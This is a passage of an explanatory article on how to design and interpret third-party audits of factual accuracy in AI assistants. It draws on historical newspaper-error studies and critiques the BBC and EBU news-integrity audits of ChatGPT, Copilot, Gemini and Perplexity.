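# Designing reliable third-party audits of factual accuracy in deployed AI assistants

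## What an accuracy audit of an AI assistant measures

An accuracy audit of an AI assistant measures how often the assistant gives people false information. An AI assistant is the whole product that a person uses, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, including the language model, web search, hidden instructions, settings and interface. An audit is third-party when someone other than the developer designs, runs and publishes it. The auditors ask one or more assistants a set of questions, save the answers, compare them with what they take to be the truth, and publish the share that was wrong.

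More people are using AI chatbots for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people do so in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source of news. The paper is a chapter of the 2026 Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. According to the university, the 2026 edition drew on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette pointed out that use is not rising in the UK or the US.

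News is a small part of what people ask about, though. The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, among them Argentina, Japan and the United States. One of its authors, Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Another 57% figure in the same survey counts people who saw or engaged with AI-written answers or summaries in the past week, with search engines as a main route, so many people meet these answers without having opened an assistant at all. Among those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Few people go on to check the source: across 27 markets, the Digital News Report found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story,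 where 9% use chatbots for news. (These are people's own accounts of their habits, which may be off in either direction.)

### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The model builds an answer one piece at a time, and the software usually picks each piece with some randomness from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. The model's training also ends on some date and includes nothing that happened later.

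The product adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of the company's documentation, states that Claude's apps add such a prompt to every conversation, that Anthropic updates it from time to time, and that the updates do not apply to the API, the interface programmers use to access the model. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt contains. The date matters for news questions because the answer to one like "who is the finance minister?" depends on it. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, so an outside auditor cannot read the instructions behind Claude's answers to news questions in those chats.

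With web search, the product sends a query to a search engine, retrieves pages and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using both that text and its training. Errors can occur when the search returns the wrong page or when the model misreports the right one.

An assistant's answers can also depend on its settings, including which model the user has picked, how much computation it may use before it answers, whether the product remembers earlier chats, and which subscription the user pays for. The user never sees some of these settings. For example, a company may send different accounts to different variants of a model as an experiment, or filter an answer before displaying it.

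A model's surroundings matter to an auditor mainly if they change how it behaves. Researchers have often assumed that they don't, because the developer interface is much more convenient to test. A script can send it thousands of questions, while an app is slow to query and may block automated use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the app and the developer interface. They ran every question five times, opened a fresh chat each time, and submitted it to the app and the developer interface within seconds of each other. They switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could not and instead told the model not to search.

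All seven systems scored lower in their apps than through the developer interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap varied widely, and in a few cases the app scored higher. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode answered 63.1% of the questions correctly through the developer interface and 53.3% in the app, while the difference for GPT 5.3 Instant was under two points.

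Wang and colleagues then tried to make the developer interface behave like the app. When they added system prompts that had circulated publicly, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4 (this figure is larger than 3.4 because it ignores the direction of each difference). Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy either. The cause is therefore something outsiders cannot examine. It might be the model itself, since the companies do not confirm that the app and the developer interface run the same one, and the study could only match each app to the closest documented model. The cause hardly matters for an auditor who wants to know what the public is told. That auditor has to test the product the public uses or show that the substitute gives the same results.

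Search makes a much bigger difference to accuracy than the route of access, at least for recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models scoring 89–97% on multiple-choice news questions with search scored 51–61% without it.

### The quantity that an audit estimates

An audit's main result is usually one number, the error rate, which is the share of *units* that the auditors judged wrong. A unit is whatever the auditors label, which can be a whole answer, a sentence, a single claim or a citation. The units come from the answers that a specific *product version* gave to a specific set of *questions* on specific *dates*. The auditors judge each unit by a *standard*, which consists of a source of truth and a rule for how bad a mistake must be before it counts.

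An invented case shows how much each of these matters. Suppose that on 10 May someone in the town of Harrowmere asks an assistant with web search turned off, "How much is a resident's parking permit, and how do I get one?" The assistant replies that a permit costs £60 a year, that residents apply on the council's website, that they need proof of address, and that the permit arrives within ten working days. This is all correct except the price, which the council raised to £65 on 1 April.

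| What the auditor changes | The new choice | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole answer; any false statement counts | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Unit | Each claim gets its own label | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Question | "How do I get a resident's permit?" (the answer leaves out the price) | 0% |
| Product version | Search is on, and the assistant finds the new price list | 0% |
| Date | 31 March, the day before the rise | 0% |
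| Standard | Only mistakes that would stop a resident from getting a permit count | 0% |

An auditor could defend any of these choices, and there are others to make. A person who checks the answer against last year's council leaflet will mark the £60 as correct. If the assistant says it does not know the price, the auditor must decide whether to count the abstention as an error, count it as a success, or leave it out.

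With many questions a further choice comes in, which is how much each of them should count. Take the whole answer as the unit. For each question *i* there is some probability *p*ᵢ that the assistant, in that version and on that date, answers it wrongly, and some weight *w*ᵢ, the question's share of all the questions that the auditor cares about. The error rate is then

E = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

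Suppose an assistant gets 2% of common questions wrong and 40% of unusual ones. If 95% of the questions people ask are common, its error rate in use is 3.9%. An audit with equal numbers of common and unusual questions would find an error rate of 21%. The auditor can't directly observe how often people ask each question or how likely the assistant is to answer it wrongly. The choice of audit questions stands in for the first, and one answer to each question, or a handful if the auditor repeats it, stands in for the second.

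### Reliability, validity and sampling error

An audit can still go wrong in several ways after the auditor has settled all this, and the remedies differ.

Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Results can differ because two people label the same answer differently, or because the product gives different answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues measured the second source of variation as test–retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the developer interface and 94.8% in the apps, so about one in twenty comparisons in the apps paired a right answer with a wrong one. Agreement was often lower on hard material. For Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, it was 80.7% on the factual knowledge test. An auditor who asked those questions once and published the list of failures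 would have got a noticeably different list the next day. The overall failure rate would move less, because many of the changes cancel out.

Answers also drift more slowly as companies update their products without announcing it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that even a model identified by name can therefore change over time. When a second audit disagrees with the first, the measurement may be unreliable or the product may have changed. Saved answers with dates help auditors tell which.

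An audit is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and even a repeatable audit can fail to do this. If an audit is meant to show how often assistants mislead people about the news, its questions should resemble the ones people ask. The Digital News Report found that asking follow-up questions is the most common use of chatbots for news, at 42% of users. An audit that consists of single questions, each in a new chat, leaves out that use. It may still be a good measure of something narrower, in which case the auditor should claim only that.

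The difference between app and developer interface is also a problem of validity. Wang and colleagues borrow the term "context validity" from psychology, where it refers to whether a result from one setting holds in another. They also checked whether the seven systems ranked the same in both settings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.52 across the nine tests. It was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a broad exam on which every system scored between 92% and 96%. A big difference between assistants will therefore probably show up in either setting, but a ranking of assistants that score within a point or two of each other deserves little trust.

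Sampling error comes from asking only some of the possible questions. If an assistant gets 10 of 100 randomly chosen questions wrong, its true error rate is plausibly between about 5.5% and 17.4%. With 100 wrong out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

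The uncertainty a range covers depends on what the auditor treats as a sample. When Wang and colleagues kept the nine tests fixed and varied only the questions within them, the interval for the gap between developer interface and app ran from 2.8 to 3.6 points. When they let the gap vary from test to test, treating the nine as a sample of possible tests, the interval ran from 1.2 to 5.6 points. The second interval is more suitable for readers who want to know about assistants in general rather than about those nine tests. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the first interval but have much less effect on the second, and it would not correct an audit that uses the wrong questions.

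### Who audits, and what they want to know

Auditors make these choices differently because they have different goals. A publisher wants to check whether assistants misreport its journalism or attribute to it things it never wrote, so it tends to ask about the news and have journalists read whole answers. Fact-checkers test whether an assistant repeats false claims already in circulation. Their questions are deliberately hard, so a high failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often the assistant is wrong in ordinary use.

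Civic groups worry that a wrong answer could, for example, send someone to a polling station on the wrong day. They check answers against official information, on questions that usually have one right answer and where a mistake can do real harm. A regulator has to decide whether a company is meeting its legal duties, so it needs evidence it can defend when the company objects. Academics often care more about what causes errors than how common they are. They study whether the search or the model failed, or whether the assistant does worse in one language than another. They therefore tend to use large automated tests, frequently through the developer interface.

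Published results vary widely. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that 45% of answers about the news had at least one significant issue. A test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which NPR reported in November 2026, found that 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the four best systems missed between 4% and 10% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. It is unclear how much of this variation comes from the assistants and how much from the auditors' methods.

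## How newspaper errors have been counted and classified

Researchers have been counting errors in newspapers since the 1930s. Like auditors of AI assistants, they had to decide what counts as an error and who judges it, and most left the judging to the people in the stories. Their methods matter here because readers may use their figures to check whether AI assistants are less accurate than journalists.

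### Asking the people in the story

Mitchell Charnley wanted evidence on the common complaint that newspapers are always wrong. For a study he published in 1936, he clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in them, asking what the paper had got wrong. He got 591 back, and 46% of those had at least one error. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, reports that people complained most often about errors of meaning, then about wrong names and titles.

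The method is simple and reaches people who know things a researcher would struggle to look up, such as what they told the reporter. Others soon copied it, including Fred Berry, who applied it to three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1967 and found errors in 54% of 270 returned stories. Later reviews do not give the number he mailed, so his response rate is unclear. Berry also split errors into objective ones, which are mistakes of fact, and subjective ones, which mislead the reader even if every fact is right.

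In 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published a much larger version, for which he sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the four-page questionnaire, which asked people to rate the severity of each error on a seven-point scale. Respondents found errors in 61% of the stories. The average was 1.36 errors per story, according to a table of Maier's that Jonathan Stray reprinted on his website.

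Maier then used the method in Europe. For *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl surveyed people named in five regional papers in each country between May and December 2008.

| Study | Newspapers | Stories returned | Any error | Objective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley (1936) | 3 in Minneapolis | 591 of 1,000 (59%) | 46% | no figure |
| Berry (1967) | 3 in the San Francisco Bay Area | 270 | 54% | no figure |
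| Maier (2005) | 14 across the US | 3,287 of 4,800 (68%) | 61% | 48% |
| Swiss papers (2012) | 5 | 504 of 1,000 (50%) | no figure | 60% |
| Italian papers (2012) | 5 | 154 of 1,000 (15%) | no figure | 52% |

The most common objective errors in all three countries were misquotations, which appeared in 21% of American stories and 27% of Swiss ones, and wrong headlines, which appeared in 15% and 27%. The most common subjective error in the United States and Switzerland was leaving out essential information, which happened in 28% and 35% of stories respectively.

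The last two columns are easy to mix up. The Swiss 60% counts only objective errors, so the comparable American figure is 48%. Porlezza's 2019 review lists the 60% in the same column as Maier's 61%, which makes the two countries' error rates look similar.

Porlezza and colleagues warn against concluding that Swiss papers are less accurate than American ones. Swiss respondents rated the objective errors they found as slightly less severe, at an average of 2.5 against 2.8, so they may have been more willing to report small ones. The mix of respondents also differed. About a quarter of the Swiss respondents were experts whom reporters had consulted, compared with 12% of the Americans.

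### Objective and subjective errors

Berry counted misquotations and wrong spellings, times, dates, addresses, titles and figures as objective errors. He counted omissions, too much or too little emphasis, and faulty headlines as subjective errors.

For *Newspaper Errors*, William Tillinghast (1982) mailed 496 stories from two San Jose newspapers to their main sources and got 270 back. The sources found errors in 47% of the returned stories. Unlike most earlier researchers, Tillinghast then showed the complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories. The reporters disputed 78% of the complaints, accepting 46% of the alleged objective errors but only 5% of the subjective ones.

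Some of his examples, from the companion article *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (1982), help explain why. One story dated a strike to 1945 when it had happened in 1953. The reporter accepted that error, since the strike had a correct date. Another story covered a judge who had stopped a city from banning certain fireworks. The judge agreed that the story was factually accurate and quoted him correctly, but complained that it made him look insensitive to the risk of fire. No record could settle that complaint. The judge knew his legal reasons and wanted them in the story, whereas the reporter had limited space and readers who cared about fires.

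A reporter and a source can also disagree about emphasis because they want different things from a story. An earlier study by Gary Lawrence and David Grey described a new school official who felt that a reporter's mention of his or her race near the top of a story overshadowed his or her qualifications. The reporter may see a detail like that as the reason the appointment is news.

Subjective errors may be more than differences of opinion. The reporters were defending their own work, and how much they conceded varied with age, with those over 35 accepting 40% of complaints and younger ones 14%. Maier argued that researchers should take subjective errors seriously because sources often found them worse than factual ones. In his American data, a source's trust in a story was more closely related to the severity of its subjective errors (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse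 relationship) than to the severity of its objective ones (−0.46). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a source who dislikes a story may both distrust it and call it misleading, whatever the story got wrong.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is also less firm than their names suggest. Whether a person said certain words is a question of fact, but many complaints about misquotation turn out to be about paraphrase. One of Tillinghast's sources complained that a paper had printed $30 as the average a gold-hunter could find in a day, when the source had told the reporter it was the least. The reporter, however, had notes in which the source used the word "average" several times. After looking at complaints like this one, Tillinghast moved misquotations from the group where Berry had put them to the subjective group, which raised subjective errors from 53% to 63% of his total.

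Headlines have moved in the other direction, since Berry classed faulty ones as subjective and Porlezza and colleagues counted wrong ones as objective. So the two most common "objective" errors in the American and Swiss studies are the two that researchers have found hardest to classify, and the 48% and 60% would be lower without them. Paraphrased quotations are likely to cause similar trouble in error categories for AI assistants, so reporting them separately is safer than only including them in a total.

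### How far to trust the respondents

Whether people answer a questionnaire may depend on whether they found a mistake. Someone with a grievance has a reason to reply, but may instead want nothing more to do with the newspaper or anyone studying it.

If nobody who ignored Maier's questionnaire had an objective error to report, the share of stories with such errors would be 33% instead of 48%. If all of them had one to report, the share would be 65%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. The same calculation gives a range of 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 8% to 93% for Italy. Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory.

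Respondents also have a stake in the stories they judge. William Blankenburg, who found errors in 60% of stories from two West Coast papers, noticed that people were less critical when they knew the reporter. When the Daily Iowan in Iowa City sent its local stories to the people they mentioned, it found that readers liked slanted stories if the slant was in their favour, according to TIME's *Call Me Mister*. Respondents may therefore complain about a fair story or fail to report a mistake that flatters them.

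People can also report only the errors they are able to see. A mayor can check her own quotation but may not know whether the crime figures in the next paragraph are right. Tillinghast's companion article lists 18 alleged objective errors. Reporters conceded 10 of the 11 that involved information about the source or from the source, but only two of the other seven. In some of the disputed cases, a number had changed after the reporter obtained it, so the source was comparing the story with newer information. The list is a selection, and a reporter's agreement does not prove that the source was right. Still, the list suggests that sources are good judges of a fairly narrow set of facts.

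Kocher and Shaw proposed comparing stories with official records instead. This avoids relying on people with a stake in the coverage, but Porlezza points out that many facts in a news story have no official record. Checking only those that do reveals little about quotations or omissions. MediaWell's *Measuring Media Accuracy* describes a more recent variant, in which researchers link newspaper coverage to databases of events to see which parts of reality the news distorts. This can reveal what papers leave out across thousands of stories, which no single source could notice.

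There is some evidence that the error rates from source surveys are not wildly inaccurate. In 2009 researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%). This is close to the American survey results, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 66%. The researchers also chose their own threshold for an error, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

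Published corrections are a much worse measure. Maier followed up 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors and found that newspapers had corrected only 23. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he writes that only about one in ten sources told the newspaper, and that others stayed silent because the error was trivial, because they thought complaining would do no good, or because they feared reprisals. Complaining made little difference, since papers corrected only four of the 130 stories that sources had complained about. The number of corrections also depends on how hard a paper looks for errors. Slate noted that the New York Times went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nine in 2004, and attributed the rise to the paper's efforts to solicit complaints. An auditor who counted users' complaints about an AI assistant would face the same problems.

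### Newspapers as a human baseline

Maier found objective errors in 48% of newspaper stories. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by public broadcasters, found a significant issue in 45% of more than 3,000 assistant answers about the news. These figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that assistants are about as accurate as the press.

One reason is length. Both studies count a whole text as faulty if it contains a single qualifying error, so a longer text has more chances to fail. If each claim in a text has probability *q* of being wrong, independently of the others, then a text with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

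1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a journalist and an AI assistant each get 2% of their claims wrong, an answer of 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a news story of 35 claims has a 51% chance. These estimates are rough because they assume errors are independent, while real errors cluster. Tillinghast still found that longer stories were more likely to contain errors, with sources reporting them in 40% of stories shorter than ten column inches and 63% of those longer than twenty.

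Changing the unit of measurement can reverse a ranking. Blankenburg found errors in 60% of stories and Berry in 54%, but Berry found more errors per story, with an average of 1.52 compared with Blankenburg's 1.17.

How severe an error must be to count makes at least as much difference. Maier's 48% includes stories whose only error was a misspelled word, and the average objective error scored 2.8 on his scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The broadcasters' 45% counts only issues that their reviewers thought significant. The choice of threshold can change a result considerably, as in Ireland, where a survey of sources accompanied the check of 54 items. Only 3.4% of the 134 people who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

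The judges differ as well. DW (2025) reported that journalists in the broadcasters' study reviewed the answers against their own expertise and professional sourcing, without knowing which assistant had written them. They had an advantage over Maier's respondents in having no personal stake in most of the events, but they lacked the first-hand knowledge of someone who was there. Tillinghast's results show how much the judge can matter. His sources found errors in 47% of stories, but the complaints that reporters accepted could have affected fewer than one in five.

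A journalist who checks an assistant's answer against published coverage may mark it correct when it repeats an error from that coverage, even though the person in the story would notice the error. Charnley's respondents said that many of the mistakes they found had already appeared in earlier articles, and a later study of two competing papers in Tucson found the same errors in both.

The newspaper studies give reason to doubt that any news source has an error rate near zero. They also offer auditors useful techniques, such as recording severity separately from the presence of an error. For some questions, an auditor could use Charnley's method directly, sending an assistant's answers about a person or organisation to them. This would work best for the facts that Tillinghast's sources judged well, such as names, job titles and what they had said.

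A proper human baseline would require a new experiment in which journalists answer the same questions as the assistants, on the same day and at about the same length. Reviewers would mark all the answers by the same rules, without knowing who or what wrote them. The journalists would also need a realistic time limit, since an assistant answers in seconds and a reporter given a whole afternoon could check every claim.

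## Journalists rating whole answers: the BBC and EBU studies

The best-known audits of AI assistants come from public broadcasters, which had their own journalists rate answers about the news. The journalists read each answer whole and reported how serious its faults were, as judges did with articles in the newspaper surveys. The BBC published the first of these audits, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, in February 2025. In October 2025 the EBU published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger audit it ran with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters. Both audits tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search.

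### How the studies worked

On 5 and 6 December 2024, the BBC's team asked each assistant 100 questions, each in a new chat. The questions were based on topics that people had been searching for on Google. The team favoured questions that someone trying to understand a story might ask, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", over requests for a single fact. Forty-five BBC journalists then reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well. In many cases the reviewer had written an article that the assistant cited.

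For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 "core" questions to the assistants in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used the free versions with default settings, because most people use those. The organisers took the questions from real search queries and kept those that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not choose questions for their difficulty or to trick the assistants. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

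Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, worked in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 answers. Refusals, failed attempts and reviewer absences reduced this to 2,709. The 271 journalists who rated them also rated 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added, but the EBU excludes these from its main figures.

The results describe assistants working under two conditions that differ from ordinary use. Every question began with an instruction naming the broadcaster that asked it, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". And the broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, lifted those blocks while they gathered the answers and restored them afterwards. The broadcasters set these conditions because they wanted to see what the assistants did with their journalism.

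The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, and the BBC also shuffled the order of the answers. The journalists could probably still recognise some of the assistants. Several broadcasters noticed, for example, that Copilot wrote short answers and that Perplexity often added a long list of links. The studies included no answers written by people, so the journalists knew that every answer came from an AI assistant.

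### What counted as a significant issue

The EBU's form had six rating questions. The 17% for accuracy below comes from adding up the counts in the report's appendix, because the EBU's headline accuracy figure also includes quotations.

| Criterion | What the journalist judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How factually accurate the answer is | 17% |
| Sourcing | Whether the sources given support the claims | 31% |
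| Quotations | Whether direct quotes match the cited source | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotes |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Whether the answer adds opinions and attributes them to the broadcaster | 6% of the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned its content |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough to understand the answer | 14% |

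The BBC's earlier form was similar. It had no separate question on quotations, but it had questions on impartiality and on how well the answer represented BBC content overall.

On each question the journalist chose between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", and the other questions used similar wording. The journalists received written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant". (EBU's companion toolkit has a much more detailed list of the ways an answer can fail.)

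The EBU also told reviewers to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later events would not count against it. Under this rule, assistants lost marks for information that was already out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

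Everyone would call that a significant error, but other cases are less clear. ChatGPT answered a question about Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. It wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had done so during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this "materially inaccurate" and unfair to the police, and expected it to lead to a complaint, though many readers would hardly have noticed the error.

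In another case, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, but its source suggested that he lacked preparation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE thought the difference very relevant. Two careful journalists could read the EBU's definition and disagree about whether this difference is "some" or "significant". The threshold reflects editors' standards, which are probably stricter than those of most people who use these products. The editors also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, as shown by DW's account of the broadcasters' campaign for AI companies to take more responsibility.

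### What the journalists found

In the BBC study, 51% of answers had at least one significant issue and 91% had an issue of some kind. According to Gemini's answer on vaping, for example, the NHS advises smokers to quit by other methods, but the NHS recommends vaping as a way to quit.

The counts in the BBC's appendix add up to 323 answers instead of 362, and the BBC does not explain the missing 39. The published percentages match the smaller total. For instance, Gemini's 46% for significant inaccuracy is 33 of 72. The BBC also states that 13% of the quotes attributed to its articles were altered or absent from the article, but it calculated this by dividing eight faulty quotes by the 62 *answers* that contained quotes. Since an answer can contain several quotes, the share of quotes that were wrong was probably lower.

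In the EBU study, 81% of answers had an issue of some kind. The rate of significant issues, 45% overall, differed considerably between assistants:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% (135 of 678) | 11% (28 of 262) | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% (124 of 675) | 4% (8 of 190) | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% (94 of 675) | 20% (59 of 290) | 13% |
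| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% (111 of 681) | 11% (33 of 311) | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% (464 of 2,709) | 12% (128 of 1,053) | 14% |

The results depended as much on the questions as on the assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The assistants did worst on questions that called for judgment and on stories whose facts had changed quickly, even if the story had since settled. With only 30 core questions, a different selection could have changed the overall result substantially, however many answers the journalists read.

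### How the definition moves the result

News coverage mostly led with the 45% figure, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers with factual errors. On the general accuracy question, 17% of answers had a significant issue, or 48% when answers with "some issues" are included. The error rate for the same 2,709 answers is therefore 17%, 45%, 48% or 81%, depending on the criterion and the threshold.

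The choice also changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini has by far the highest overall rate of significant issues, at 76%, but the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy, at 14%. Its lead over Perplexity on accuracy could be due to chance, though its lead over ChatGPT probably isn't. A reader who saw only the overall figure would conclude that Gemini was the assistant most likely to misinform people, when its reviewers mostly objected to how it cited its sources.

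However, one in five Gemini answers with direct quotes had a significant problem with those quotes, about twice the rate for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The EBU's published accuracy figure of 20% counts answers that failed on general accuracy, quotations, or both. By that measure, Gemini's advantage disappears, and all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%.

Adding quotations raises the share of significantly inaccurate answers from 17% to 20%, or from 464 answers to around 540. But 128 answers had a significant problem with quotations, so in at least half of these the journalist had not marked the answer as significantly inaccurate overall. Apparently many reviewers did not think of a misquotation as a factual error. This effect is visible because the EBU asked about quotations separately. Researchers studying newspaper errors also disagreed about how to classify misquotations.

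The EBU found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, partly because it counted every answer without a direct link to a specific page as having one. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers. Dropping the rule would have lowered Gemini's rate to about 30% if those answers had no other sourcing faults, but many probably did. The rule is defensible because readers can't check a claim that has no source, but it makes a product's headline score depend heavily on how it formats its answers. Excluding Gemini lowers the average across the assistants from 45% to about 34%.

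The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have made this worse. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" while linking to some other outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in its wording. If so, people who ask about the news without naming a broadcaster would see this fault much less often. The organisers could have tested this by asking some of the questions again without the instruction, but the report describes no such comparison. The instruction also made possible some errors that an ordinary question would not. For example, Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, when it did.

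These are harms to a publisher, since readers may blame it for something it never reported. But they are weaker evidence of how often assistants mislead the public in general.

### Differences between broadcasters

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in one broadcaster's set to 67% in another's. For accuracy, including quotations, it ranged from 8% to 40%, and for sourcing, from 14% to 51%.

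Chance can't easily explain gaps that wide. Each set has about 118 answers, so if every broadcaster's true rate were 45%, about 19 in 20 broadcasters should have measured rates between roughly 36% and 54%. This range assumes the answers are independent, although answers to the same question tend to go wrong together. Different questions can't explain the gaps either, because every broadcaster used the same 30.

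That leaves several explanations. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or have less to draw on when a broadcaster's website is small or hard for software to read. The EBU found that answers to questions in English were more likely to include at least one link. Journalists at some broadcasters may also have been stricter than those at others. The EBU acknowledges all of these possibilities and warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

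The design could not separate differences between the assistants' answers from differences between the reviewers, because each broadcaster's journalists rated only the answers their own organisation had collected. If journalists in one country flagged 60% of answers and those in another flagged 30%, the data would look the same whether the assistants were twice as bad in the first country's language or its journalists were less tolerant of a missing caveat. Some broadcasters shared a language, such as ARD, ZDF and the Swiss SRF in German, and the BBC, CBC, NPR and DW in English. Having two broadcasters that shared a language rate the same hundred answers would have shown how much of the gap came from the reviewers.

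One of the EBU's examples has a similar problem. Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT both asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada listed Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to VRT listed the European Union. The EBU labels this as different facts for different users, but the two answers also differ in assistant, language and requested source, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

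### Whether the ratings were consistent

To check whether reviewers apply a form consistently, researchers usually have two or more of them rate the same answers independently, then calculate how far they agree beyond chance. The EBU report contains no such figure. It refers to the "original evaluator" of an answer, which suggests that one journalist rated each. The BBC ran a small test for its earlier study using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It reported "moderate agreement" but not the value, the number of answers tested, or whether reviewers agreed more about accuracy than about context.

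The EBU's journalists rated about 11 answers each on average, and each broadcaster had about 12 journalists, so one unusually strict journalist would not distort a broadcaster's result much. But the result would be distorted if the whole newsroom was strict. The project teams tried to prevent this with the shared briefings and examples, but nobody measured whether it worked.

The EBU instead had project teams at each broadcaster check every "significant" rating to see whether the journalist had given clear evidence and put the problem in the right category. The teams compared similar cases and consulted the journalist where necessary, and a central team then reviewed the data again. This should have removed many unjustified complaints. The report describes no similar check of answers in which the journalists had found no problems, so any errors they missed there probably went undetected.

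A one-sided check like this lowers the reported error rate. In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 40 have a significant issue. The reviewers miss 4 of those and wrongly flag 6 of the other 60, so they report 42. A check that removes all the wrong flags but finds none of the missed errors lowers the count to 36. The unchecked count of 42 was closer to the true 40 because the missed errors and wrong flags partly cancelled out. Rechecking even a small random sample of unflagged answers would have let the EBU estimate how many errors its journalists had missed.

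So the strict editorial threshold probably makes the 45% higher than it would be if ordinary readers had rated the answers, while the one-sided check makes it lower than it would be under the journalists' own standard. The published data are not enough to tell which effect is bigger.

### Have the assistants improved?

The EBU also compared the BBC's results from the two studies. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in May and June 2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and the number of refusals fell from 13 to one.

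On a simple calculation, the fall from 51% to 37% is too large to be explained by chance in which answers the journalists saw (95% confidence interval about 6 to 22 points). The fall in inaccuracy is less certain, with an interval from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 13 points. Gemini's inaccuracy rate went from 46% to 25% and Copilot's also improved, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not.

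It's much harder to say that the assistants themselves got better, because so much else changed:

- The BBC first tested ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro, then switched to the free versions of all three. If paying customers get better answers, this would have hidden some of the improvement.
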